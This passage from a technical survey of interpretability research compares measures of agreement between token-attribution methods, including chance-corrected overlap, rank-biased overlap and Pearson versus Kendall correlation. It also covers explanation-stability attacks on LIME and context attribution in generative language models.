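| Gradient times input | .59 | .56–.60 | .68 | .64–.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | .60 | .58–.59 | .69 | .66–.68 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | .58 | .58–.64 | .66 | .66–.70 |

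Integrated Gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60 and with the other methods at 0.58 to 0.59. Gradient times input agreed with the method closest to it only 0.01 more than with its own shuffled scores. These results give no sign that either method agrees with others beyond chance, but the differences are too small to show that either avoids the tokens that others select.

The shuffled baselines also change the comparison between tokens and spans. They average about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, so the overall scores of 0.61 and 0.69 are each only about 0.03 above chance. The apparent advantage of spans came mostly from baselines calculated with too small a k.

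Shuffling is also an imperfect control. If high scores tend to be adjacent, shuffling separates them and can create extra peaks, so a shuffled profile may yield more tokens than the original.

### Averaging only the positive scores

Kamp and colleagues then looked for a better threshold than the mean of all scores. Some methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the predicted label. These scores lower the mean, so weak positive peaks can exceed it more easily.

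Method A's scores for the film review illustrate this if we suppose that "plot" and "drags" counted against the positive label, with scores of −.08 and −.40. The mean of all ten scores is then .113. "But" scores .20, which is higher than this mean and both neighbouring scores, so the rule selects it along with "acting" and "superb". If the threshold is instead the mean of the eight positive scores, .201, "but" falls just below it and is not selected. With either threshold, the rule leaves out "drags", the second most important word by magnitude, because the rule can select only tokens that support the prediction.

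Kamp and colleagues tried the mean, the median, and the mean plus or minus one or two standard deviations, each calculated from all scores and from positive scores only. Some thresholds were clearly too strict. The mean plus two standard deviations left Integrated Gradients with fewer than one token per input on average. The mean of the positive scores came closest to the number of words that people highlighted, with these results for tokens:

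| Method | Average k, mean of all scores | Average k, mean of positive scores | Agreement with own shuffled scores, positive mean | Agreement with other methods, positive mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 3.3 | .55 | .55–.81 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 3.6 | .55 | .55–.81 |
| Plain gradient | 4.6 | 4.6 | .56 | .58–.68 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 3.5 | .55 | .55–.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3 | 3.5 | .55 | .55–.58 |
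| Integrated Gradients times input | 5.7 | 3.8 | .55 | .57–.65 |

The plain gradient's k did not change because all of its scores are positive. It fell for the other methods, most of all for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

Kamp and colleagues report that every method now beats its baseline, on both tokens and spans. But when each method is compared with the one it agrees with least, four of the six only equal their baseline on tokens to two decimal places, and three only equal it on spans. Integrated Gradients beats its baseline even though its agreement with other methods fell from 0.58–0.59 to 0.55–0.58, because its agreement with its own shuffled scores fell further, from 0.60 to 0.55.

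The new threshold therefore mainly corrects selections that were too large. It produces short explanations, about as long as the human ones, and no pair of methods falls below the baseline. However, it doesn't bring the two outlying methods much closer to the rest. Kamp and colleagues also tested it on only one task and one model, and they used the same sentences to choose the threshold and to evaluate it.

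### Measures that correct for chance

A researcher can also build the chance level into the measure. Researchers who select variables for statistical models have long compared subsets this way, usually to check whether a procedure selects the same variables when the data change slightly. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists correction for chance among the properties such a measure should have, and notes that many widely used measures lack at least one of them.

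For two sets of the same size, *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) uses an index proposed by Kuncheva:

consistency = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

Dividing the top and bottom by kn shows that this is feature agreement corrected for chance:

consistency = (feature agreement − k/n) / (1 − k/n).

The chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two sets overlap only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. For the plain gradient and gradient times input on AG News, the feature agreement of 0.61 becomes (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 that Kuncheva proposed as a sign of high stability.

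The next table applies the correction to the film review, where B shares A's top four tokens and C ranks A's top word last.

| k | A and B, raw | A and B, corrected | A and C, raw | A and C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 | .17 |
| 5 | .80 | .60 | .60 | .20 |
| 6 | .67 | .17 | .67 | .17 |
| 7 | .57 | −.43 | .86 | .52 |
| 8 | .75 | −.25 | .88 | .38 |
| 9 | .89 | −.11 | .89 | −.11 |

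At k = 9, a raw agreement of 0.89 is slightly below chance. But correcting for chance doesn't remove the need to choose k, because B still looks much closer to A than C does at k = 4, while C looks much closer at k = 7.

Dynamic cutoffs need a measure that allows sets of different sizes. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) counts at least 16 stability measures and adopts one by Nogueira and Brown, the only one to satisfy all five of their requirements, including this one. For M methods, it can use the same relevance r(w) as agreement@k. If the methods select k̄ tokens on average,

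stability = 1 − [M/(M − 1) × mean of r(w)(1 − r(w)) over all n tokens] / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)].

The numerator is how often the methods disagree about whether to select a token, and the denominator is how often they would be expected to disagree if they selected tokens at random. In the earlier example of a set of three tokens inside a set of seven, agreement@k is 0.71 regardless of text length. The corrected measure is 0.47 for a 20-token text but only 0.20 for a ten-token text, where a set of seven would contain most of the other set by chance.

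Correcting for chance matters just as much for measures that give credit for near misses, such as the span comparison. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give credit when two sets contain different but similar features, using all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. The only one of these measures without a chance correction behaved very differently from the others.

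*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) applies the same form of correction to models that take DNA sequences as input. Han and Kim measured how much of a known binding pattern an attribution method recovers, and found that the chance level varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins. They also object to treating 0.5 as the midpoint for agreement between methods. When two methods each select 20 of 512 positions, the Jaccard index expected by chance (the share of all selected positions that both select) is 0.02. With so many positions, correcting for chance often changes little; one protein's recovery score went from 0.59 to 0.56. Sentences are much shorter, so chance accounts for more of the raw score.

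The top of the scale can also be misleading, because some methods give different explanations when rerun and so can't reasonably be expected to agree perfectly with another method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on tabular data without changing the model or input. For one refused loan, two runs had none of their top three features in common, because SHAP had drawn different random samples of background data.

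### Preferences that raise the chance level

All these formulas assume that an uninformative method selects every token with equal probability. Real methods favor some tokens over others, and two methods that favor the same tokens will agree more often than the formulas predict. Suppose that two methods each select the first token of a 20-token text half the time, whatever the model does, and otherwise pick one of the other 19 at random. Their top tokens will match about 26% of the time, compared with 5% for purely random selections.

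Han and Kim found an effect of this kind in the DNA data, where binding sites tend to lie near the centre of each sequence. Accounting for this raised the chance level for one protein from 0.04 to 0.07. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which studies models that analyse heart ultrasound, argues for measuring the chance level instead of calculating it. The network's design gives attribution maps a structure even when they contain no information about the input, so the researchers score random maps through the same pipeline.

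For text, the shuffled baseline doesn't capture such preferences, because shuffling destroys any tendency to favour full stops or the start of a sentence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured these tendencies directly. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and recorded the top token from six attribution methods. Without any preference, the top tokens would have fallen evenly across the 20 positions.

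They measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. The plain gradient's choice of positions also differed most from the other methods' in five of the six combinations of model and artificial dataset. On e-SNLI, it had been one of the methods that agreed more with the others, so which method looks like the outlier can depend on the task and the model.

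Kamp and colleagues also tested the methods on a real task, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, which they put in all six possible orders, so a method with no preference for position would select its top token equally often from the first, second and third sentence. With BERT, the top token came slightly more often from the last sentence. These experiments all used k = 1, so they do not test whether the peak rule or its new threshold would work on a second task.

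## Measures that need no cutoff

A cutoff gives the kth token full weight and the next token none, while Kendall's tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight. Other measures count every token but give more weight to the important ones. Rank-biased overlap weights tokens by their position in the ranking, and Pearson correlation weights them by the size of their scores. If either works well, researchers don't have to choose between a top-k comparison and a full-ranking one.

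### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, wanted to compare ranked lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, takes the feature agreement at every depth and averages it with shrinking weights:

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + p³A₄ + …)

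Here A₁ is the feature agreement of the top 1, A₂ of the top 2, and so on. The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that a reader who starts with the first token in both rankings continues to the next after each token. Rank-biased overlap is the average agreement at the depth where this reader stops.

The next table applies the measure to the film review. B has the same top four tokens as A in the same order, and C ranks A's top token, "superb", last. D keeps "superb" first but reverses the other nine tokens, and E only swaps "superb" and "drags". All the rankings contain the same ten tokens, so agreement beyond the tenth counts as complete.

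| Compared with A | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | .33 | .98 | .93 |
| C | .33 | .12 | .66 |
| D | −.60 | .70 | .71 |
| E | .96 | .50 | .90 |
| Random order, on average | .00 | .20 | .65 |

Tau is the same for B and C, but rank-biased overlap is higher for B at every value of p, with a large gap at p = 0.5 and a clear one at p = 0.9. Feature agreement, by contrast, was higher for B at k = 4 and for C at k = 7.

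D and E show that the choice of p can still decide the result. At p = 0.5, D scores closer to A than E does, because D has the right word in first place. At p = 0.9, E scores much closer to A than D does. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 tokens for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.9. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) uses p values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for search results, which correspond to 5, 10 and 20 documents. Choosing p is therefore much like choosing k, except that a small change in p changes the score only slightly and no token drops out of the comparison altogether.

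The last row of the table is a bigger problem for short texts. Since chance feature agreement at depth d is d/n for a text of n tokens, the weighted average works out as

expected rank-biased overlap = (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 this gives a chance level of 0.65 for 10 tokens, 0.46 for 19 and 0.06 for 179. C's score of 0.66 is no better than chance, although it looks like moderate agreement. The chance level for 10 tokens is high because 39% of the weight falls on depths of ten or more, where any two rankings of the same ten tokens must agree. Dragnev also notes in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings* that scores are hard to interpret without a reference value.

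One way to keep the chance level steady is to let p depend on the length of the ranking. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d in their study of repeated SHAP runs. If d is the number of features being ranked, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.65 for 10 features and 0.64 for 20, and it never falls below 0.63. Inputs of different lengths then have nearly the same chance level, but only about the top third of the scale is left to show agreement better than chance. The average stopping depth also equals the full length of the ranking, so the measure loses much of its focus on the top-ranked features.

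Researchers who trace a model's output back to its training documents already use rank-biased overlap. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports it alongside Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) prefers it to Spearman's, partly because the lowest ranks dominate Spearman's and partly because Spearman's can't compare lists that contain different documents. The first reason applies equally to tokens, but the second doesn't, because two explanations of one decision normally score the same tokens.

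### Tied scores

Rank-biased overlap depends on which tokens are in the top d, and tied scores leave that undetermined. In the 2009–2014 web search data that Corsi and Urbano examined, an average of 72% of rankings contained ties. Ties can be just as common in explanations. Sparsemax gave seven of the ten tokens in the film review a weight of exactly zero, and if the user caps the length of a LIME explanation, every word beyond the cap also gets a weight of zero.

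Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by a fixed rule, the easiest solution, can inflate the score. If software sorts tied documents by their identifiers, the documents appear in the same order in both rankings, so the rankings seem to agree. Similarly, if a sorting routine left tied tokens in sentence order, two explanations that gave the same three tokens the same ranks and every other token zero would score a perfect 1.

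Corsi and Urbano compare three ways of handling ties explicitly. Webber and colleagues' original approach gives all tied items the top rank of their group, as in a sports table where two runners share second place. The second averages the agreement over every possible order of the tied items. The third also considers every order, but divides by the overlap that can be measured given the ties, so two rankings with identical ties can still score 1.

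For the two explanations with seven zeros, the first and last approaches give 1, while averaging over all orders gives 0.92 at p = 0.9. If a zero means that the model ignored the token, the tied tokens really do share a rank, and the first approach fits. If the scores were too small to tell apart, the tie reflects missing information, and one of the other two approaches makes more sense. Corsi and Urbano intend averaging for comparisons with a reference ranking and the corrected version for comparisons without one, so the corrected version suits comparing two attribution methods, neither of which is known to be right.

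### Correlating the scores themselves

Rank-biased overlap assumes that importance falls with rank at the same rate in every text. In reality, one review may have a single decisive word and another may have ten. Pearson correlation uses the scores, so it can reflect this difference. For scores aᵢ and bᵢ with means ā and b̄,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ).

A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so it doesn't matter that LIME and SHAP use different scales. The signs of the scores do affect the result. In the film review, the correlation between A and B is 0.97, but it would fall to 0.54 if A gave "drags" and "plot" negative scores while B still returned only magnitudes. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to take absolute values before computing the correlation.

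*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that Pearson's r should replace Kendall's tau. Its example is two invented explanations of the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One gives the first six words scores rising from .01 to .06 and "great" a score of 1.00. The other gives the six words scores falling from .06 to .01 and "great" a score of .80. Both score "great" far above the other words, and Pearson's r is 0.99, but tau is −0.43 because the explanations rank 15 of the 21 word pairs in opposite orders.

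Rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5 is only 0.73 for these explanations because it gives some weight to the order of the six unimportant words. So r has an advantage when only one word matters.

Jukić and colleagues then compared tau and r on real explanations. They trained a BiLSTM with attention and DistilBERT five times each, and explained complete test sets with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The datasets were SST and IMDB, which contain film reviews; SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective from objective text about films; and TREC, where the task is to tell questions about people from questions about other entities. r was always higher than tau, except between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on the BiLSTM, where both were 1. Jukić and colleagues take this as a sign that tau harshly penalized small differences between tokens of similar importance, and they consider the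 r values a better estimate of agreement.

Higher figures alone don't show this, because the two measures use their scales differently. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution,

tau = (2/π) × arcsin r.

Under this formula, an r of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44. The two numbers then describe the same relationship, and noise among unimportant tokens does not cause the gap between them. The next table uses the formula to check some of the results. Each cell contains the observed tau, the observed r, and the tau implied by that r. The implied tau is approximate because the reported values are averages over many texts.

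| Methods and model | SUBJ | SST | TREC | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | .43 / .64 / .44 | .35 / .54 / .36 | .15 / .33 / .21 | .28 / .60 / .41 |
| Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | .62 / .78 / .57 | .70 / .87 / .67 | .66 / .85 / .65 | .68 / .94 / .78 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, DistilBERT | .24 / .44 / .29 | .19 / .34 / .22 | .16 / .30 / .19 | .28 / .51 / .34 |
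| Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, DistilBERT | .36 / .58 / .39 | .31 / .54 / .36 | .42 / .71 / .50 | .29 / .55 / .37 |

For the BiLSTM on SUBJ and SST, the observed tau is about as high as r implies, or a little higher, so the difference in scale accounts for the whole gap between them. On IMDB, tau is lower than implied in all four rows, by 0.06 to 0.13. We would expect this if the methods agreed better on the large scores than on the many small ones in a long review, so r probably reflects some agreement here that tau does not. The DistilBERT results on the shorter texts also suggest this, but mostly less strongly.

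The results of Jukić and colleagues also differ from those of Neely and colleagues by more than the choice of measure can explain. With a BiLSTM, Neely and colleagues reported a tau of 0.87 between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on SST-2, while Jukić and colleagues found 0.35 on SST. Using r instead of tau raised Jukić and colleagues' figure only to 0.54.

### How one large score can dominate

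Pearson correlation reduces the influence of small scores, but it can give too much weight to a single large one. In the film review, "superb" alone contributes about two thirds of the covariance between A and B. The correlation would still be 0.94 without it, so the high overall value of 0.97 is not misleading here. However, the overall value does not reflect the correlation of −0.99 among the six low-scored tokens.

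Suppose the other methods use A's scores in a different order. D, which reverses everything except "superb", has an r of 0.64 with A, while E, which only swaps the top two words, has an r of 0.63. If A and D both scored "superb" at 3.00 instead of 0.90, their r would rise to 0.97, the same as between A and B, even though D ranks A's second most important word last. A researcher who sees only r = 0.97 can't tell whether two methods agree on the top four words or on just one.

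Changes that barely affect the scores can also matter to users. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP, they found that the top three features could change substantially even when the two sets of scores were very close, because features with similar scores had swapped places. A measure that ignores small differences in score will miss such changes.

Tau and r can even lead to different conclusions about whether an intervention worked. Jukić and colleagues suspected that explanations disagree because a network's representations of different words are too similar. They tried two penalties during training. Conicity penalizes representations that point in similar directions, and tying penalizes representations that move away from their own word's embedding. Tying raised average agreement on every dataset and both models, whichever measure they used. For the BiLSTM on SUBJ, tau rose from 0.52 to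 0.65 and r from 0.66 to 0.88.

Conicity had less consistent effects on the BiLSTM. On SUBJ, it lowered tau from 0.52 to 0.48 but raised r from 0.66 to 0.70. On IMDB, it raised tau from 0.47 to 0.52 but lowered r from 0.72 to 0.64. These changes are small, but on either dataset, a study that reported only tau could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether conicity helps from one that reported only r.

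Jukić and colleagues also used r to examine which texts produce the most agreement. Contrary to their expectation, methods agreed less on examples that the model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones, whose predicted class kept changing during training. On SUBJ, the average r was 0.28 for easy examples and 0.48 for ambiguous ones, and the other three datasets showed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that an easy example contains so much evidence for the right answer that no small change affects the prediction much, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure. The choice of r may also have contributed, because if easy examples spread importance over many words, they will seldom have the one very large score that pushes r up.

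### Which measures make explanations look unstable

The choice of measure matters just as much when researchers test whether a single method gives stable explanations. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) attacked LIME by replacing words in a text with similar ones. The replacements had to preserve the text's meaning and the model's prediction while changing the explanation as much as possible. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold.

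Burger and colleagues used nine measures and four thresholds in their experiment, with 50 texts for each combination. Three of the measures were rank-biased overlap with different values of p. Another three were the Jaccard index, Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved, and a measure they call Kendall's tau. They converted the footrule and tau to similarities between 0 and 1. The last three were versions of the Jaccard index, the footrule and tau that give more weight to words with high LIME scores.

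The model was DistilBERT, and the texts were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on the symptom descriptions.

| Measure | Similarity below 30% | Below 40% | Below 50% | Below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Kendall's tau", weighted | 42 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Spearman's footrule | 18 | 58 | 92 | 100 |
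| Spearman's footrule, weighted | 4 | 28 | 60 | 94 |
| Jaccard | 6 | 52 | 98 | 100 |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 28 |

At a 50% threshold, LIME looks completely unstable by one measure and almost perfectly stable by another. Burger and colleagues judged Kendall's tau far too sensitive, because LIME's random variation between runs alone could push it below the threshold. They also considered Jaccard and the footrule too sensitive at the 50% and 60% thresholds. Weighted Jaccard and rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9 seemed too coarse. Rank-biased overlap in general offered the best balance, if researchers adjust p to the threshold.

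The paper's formula for Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, while the usual formula counts the pairs of words that the lists put in opposite order. The paper's version is in effect rank agreement over the whole list. Its poor result is therefore further evidence that rank agreement is too sensitive to small shifts, and doesn't apply to the usual Kendall's tau.

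The thresholds aren't equivalent either, because a similarity of 50% requires different amounts of change under different measures. Nobody knows how many of the explanations had changed in a way that matters. Burger and colleagues could use LIME's random variation to judge whether a measure was too sensitive, but they had nothing comparable for judging whether it was too coarse.

Part of the coarseness came from the search for replacements. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared the original search, which accepts the best replacement at each step, with a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates whole sets of replacements. With the genetic algorithm, the success rate on the symptom descriptions rose from 39% to 65% for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.9 at the 60% threshold, and from 18% to 40% for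 weighted Jaccard. The comparison used only 20 texts per dataset, but the increases are large. The attack also had to keep the most important words in the explanation, which makes success harder under any measure that depends mainly on those words.

Some of the sensitivity came from the replacement words. In one text, the attack changed "vomit" to "puked", and "puked" appeared in the new explanation. Jaccard treats these as two unrelated words. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gave partial credit for replacements, based on how similar the two words' embeddings are. At the 60% threshold on the symptom descriptions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 18% with Jaccard and from 100% to zero with the footrule. With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, the rate stayed at 24%.

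This correction may raise scores too much, since embeddings often give even unrelated words some similarity, as Burger and colleagues acknowledge for "good" and "frog". It is also unnecessary when two attribution methods explain the same text, because no words have changed. The low Jaccard and footrule scores in these experiments are therefore weak evidence against using those measures to compare two methods. The problem with rank agreement would remain, because small shifts in the ranking cause it.

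### Allowing for small shifts in position

Top-k comparison also ignores how close one explanation's top features are to the other's in the input. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out that if an explanation of an image moves by a single pixel, its top pixels may no longer overlap with the old ones, although a person would hardly see the difference. They found that even random noise could look like a strong attack on an explanation when they measured its effect by top-k overlap.

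Their solution is to count a selected pixel as a match if it lies within w pixels of one that the other explanation selected. If S and T are the two top-k sets and N(S) contains S and all pixels within that distance, the measure is

tolerant agreement = (number of pixels in T that are also in N(S)) / k.

A tolerance of one pixel raised agreement after an attack from near 40% to above 90% for Integrated Gradients on two datasets of small greyscale images. In a survey that showed people explanations before and after such changes, about 70% of the answers fitted the tolerant measure better than ordinary overlap. However, Kamath and colleagues counted an answer in favour of the tolerant measure even if the participant found the two explanations dissimilar, as long as both seemed related to the image.

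Tolerance also raises the agreement expected by chance. In one dataset, each image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the comparison used the top 100. Two random selections of 100 pixels would overlap by about 13%, but with a tolerance of one pixel, about 70% of one selection would count as matching the other. Real explanations tend to select clusters of pixels, so their chance level may be lower. Even so, part of the increase from 40% to 90% probably comes from the looser definition of a match.

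With a tolerance of one token, hardly anything in a short text would count as disagreement. A's top four tokens in the film review are "drags", "but", "acting" and "superb", which together with their neighbours cover everything except the first word and the full stop. C's top four are "acting", "but", "plot" and "throughout", so its agreement with A rises from 0.5 to 1, although C ranks "superb" last. Distance in a sentence is also a poor guide to meaning, since neighbouring words can support opposite decisions. The syntactic spans of Kamp and colleagues are a more sensible counterpart for text, because they group words by phrase.

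The tolerant measure still requires choosing k, as well as w. Kamath and colleagues also propose a version without k, which replaces each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood and then computes Kendall's or Spearman's correlation over the whole image. Applied to text, this version would blend the score of "superb" with those of "is" and "throughout", and the correlation would again give unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones.

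## Explanations of generative language models

Most of the experiments so far explained classifiers, which make one decision about a fairly short text. A generative language model makes a new decision for every token it writes. Its input can be thousands of tokens long and includes everything it has already written. Users can also ask the model for its reasons, but a free-text reply contains no scores and may mention only a few of the input's words, so there is no full ranking to correlate.

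### When output becomes input

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution method that explains "noir" could give high scores both to "Le chien est", which helps determine what kind of word comes next, and to "black", which supplies the meaning. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this example to separate the question of what helped the model predict the next token from the question of which part of the prompt accounts for it. To answer the second question, researchers leave the model's own words in place but give them no score.

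Confusing the two can lead someone to look for an error in the wrong place. If a summary contains an invented fact, the words just before it may receive most of the score, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 general-knowledge questions. On average, 36% of the total score went to formatting tokens, 29% to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions. Comparing two methods over the whole input would therefore mostly mean comparing their scores for tokens the user didn't write.

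Nguyen also changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. The first change was to stop scoring the words the model had generated. The others changed the number being explained, which could be the chosen token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or its logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability).

| Settings compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top 5 |
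|---|---|---|
| Own words scored or not scored | .63 | .56 |
| Logit and log-probability | .57 | .60 |
| Logit and probability | .62 | .54 |
| Log-probability and probability | .47 | .43 |

The method, model and generated token were the same throughout, so two studies could disagree this much even if they used the same attribution method. The values in the last row can be low because Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path. At any single point, the gradients of a probability and its logarithm differ only by a scalar factor, but that factor changes along the path.

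The last row has the largest change by both measures. The smallest change is in the first row by Spearman correlation and in the second by top-5 overlap, but the differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

### Words, sentences or passages

Long inputs make the problem of unimportant tokens much worse. If two methods agree perfectly on the top ten tokens of a 3,000-token prompt and order the rest at random, the expected Kendall's tau is below 0.01.

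Scoring larger units shortens the ranking. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of context attribution, which is tracing a generated statement back to the parts of the supplied text that led to it. It mostly scored sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. If two methods both ranked those two first but ordered the other 96 at random, tau would still be only about 0.04.

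Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of at least two. Usually only a handful of sentences qualified. This dynamic cutoff has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it can miss evidence that appears twice, because removing either copy may barely change the probability.

Single words are also a poor unit when meaning depends on a phrase. *CafGa* (2025) gives the example "made it worth it" and offers a tool that lets users choose which words to score together. In 64% of comparisons, participants found the explanations people made with the tool the most helpful.

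In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether the unit affects how much an explanation reveals about a model. Three models answered a question about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each would answer another question about the same passage, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

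| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Using the top three units instead of one raised the average gain for sentences from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while the gain for words stayed close to zero. A sentence contains far more text than a word, so the same k selects different amounts of evidence. But the amount of text can't fully explain the difference, because adding the top words to the sentence made the predictions worse.

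The model's reasoning before answering helped most, though much of that help was not specific to the model. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning but predicted the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points. The reasoning evidently contains a lot of information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers.

### Removal tests and rank correlations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated context attribution with both a top-k test and a rank correlation. The top-k test removes the k highest-scored sentences and measures how much less likely the original response becomes:

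top-k drop = log P(response with full context) − log P(response without the top k sentences).

The top-k comparison used k = 1, 3 and 5. The rank-correlation test removed many random sets of sentences and predicted the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sentences that remained. It then computed Spearman's correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response.

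This correlation ranks removals instead of sentences, so it largely avoids the usual objection to full rankings. Swapping two sentences with scores near zero hardly changes any of the sums. However, it measures how well one explanation predicts the model's behaviour and doesn't compare two explanations.

ContextCite, the method introduced in the same paper, fits a linear model to the results of random removals, much as LIME does, but with a penalty that sets many scores to exactly zero. With only 32 removals, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. A successor, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), keeps the removal test at k = 1 and 3 but replaces the rank correlation with a measure of how much the response's meaning changes when the top segments are removed. Both of its tests therefore evaluate only the top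 of the ranking.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports results on both original tests for four methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TracLLM repeatedly splits the context and keeps the highest-scoring parts, and TokenShapley estimates Shapley values from the model's internal representations. The next table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on two question-answering datasets; higher values are better.

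| Method | TyDi QA, drop at k = 1 | Drop at k = 5 | Rank correlation | HotpotQA, drop at k = 1 | Drop at k = 5 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 120.0 | .96 | 45.2 | 92.2 | .87 |
| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 146.4 | .94 | 92.2 | 126.4 | .85 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 147.3 | .76 | 88.7 | 125.5 | .81 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 140.3 | .56 | 3.5 | 16.7 | .12 |

On TyDi QA, a different method scores best on each measure. TracLLM's drop is half of AttriBoT's at k = 1 but slightly larger at k = 5, and ContextCite has the best rank correlation despite the smallest drop at k = 5. Trinh and colleagues describe the two tests as giving similar rankings of the methods. That description fits the results for Llama 3 8B better, where ContextCite does best on both tests in all three main datasets.

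Each test also favours methods that resemble it. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each source. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the rank correlation, because it fits its scores to the same kind of random removals that the test uses.

### Context attribution after the model learns the answer

Trinh and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens to attribution when a model has already been trained on the information in its context. They built a set of cybersecurity questions, each with six passages, and trained copies of three models on the source documents for three of the six. They then ranked the passages with each original model and its trained copy, and compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap.

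At p = 0.5, which puts most of the weight on the first two passages, the overlap between rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56. Trinh and colleagues call this low, and even two random orders of six passages would score about 0.33. AttriBoT and TracLLM scored 0.34 to 0.36 on the two smaller models, so their rankings before and after training were barely more alike than random orders.

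They repeated the comparison at p = 0.8. The scores changed, but the methods compared with one another in largely the same way, so the conclusions did not depend on this parameter. Scores at the two settings are not comparable because chance overlap for a complete ranking of six passages rises to about 0.62 at p = 0.8.

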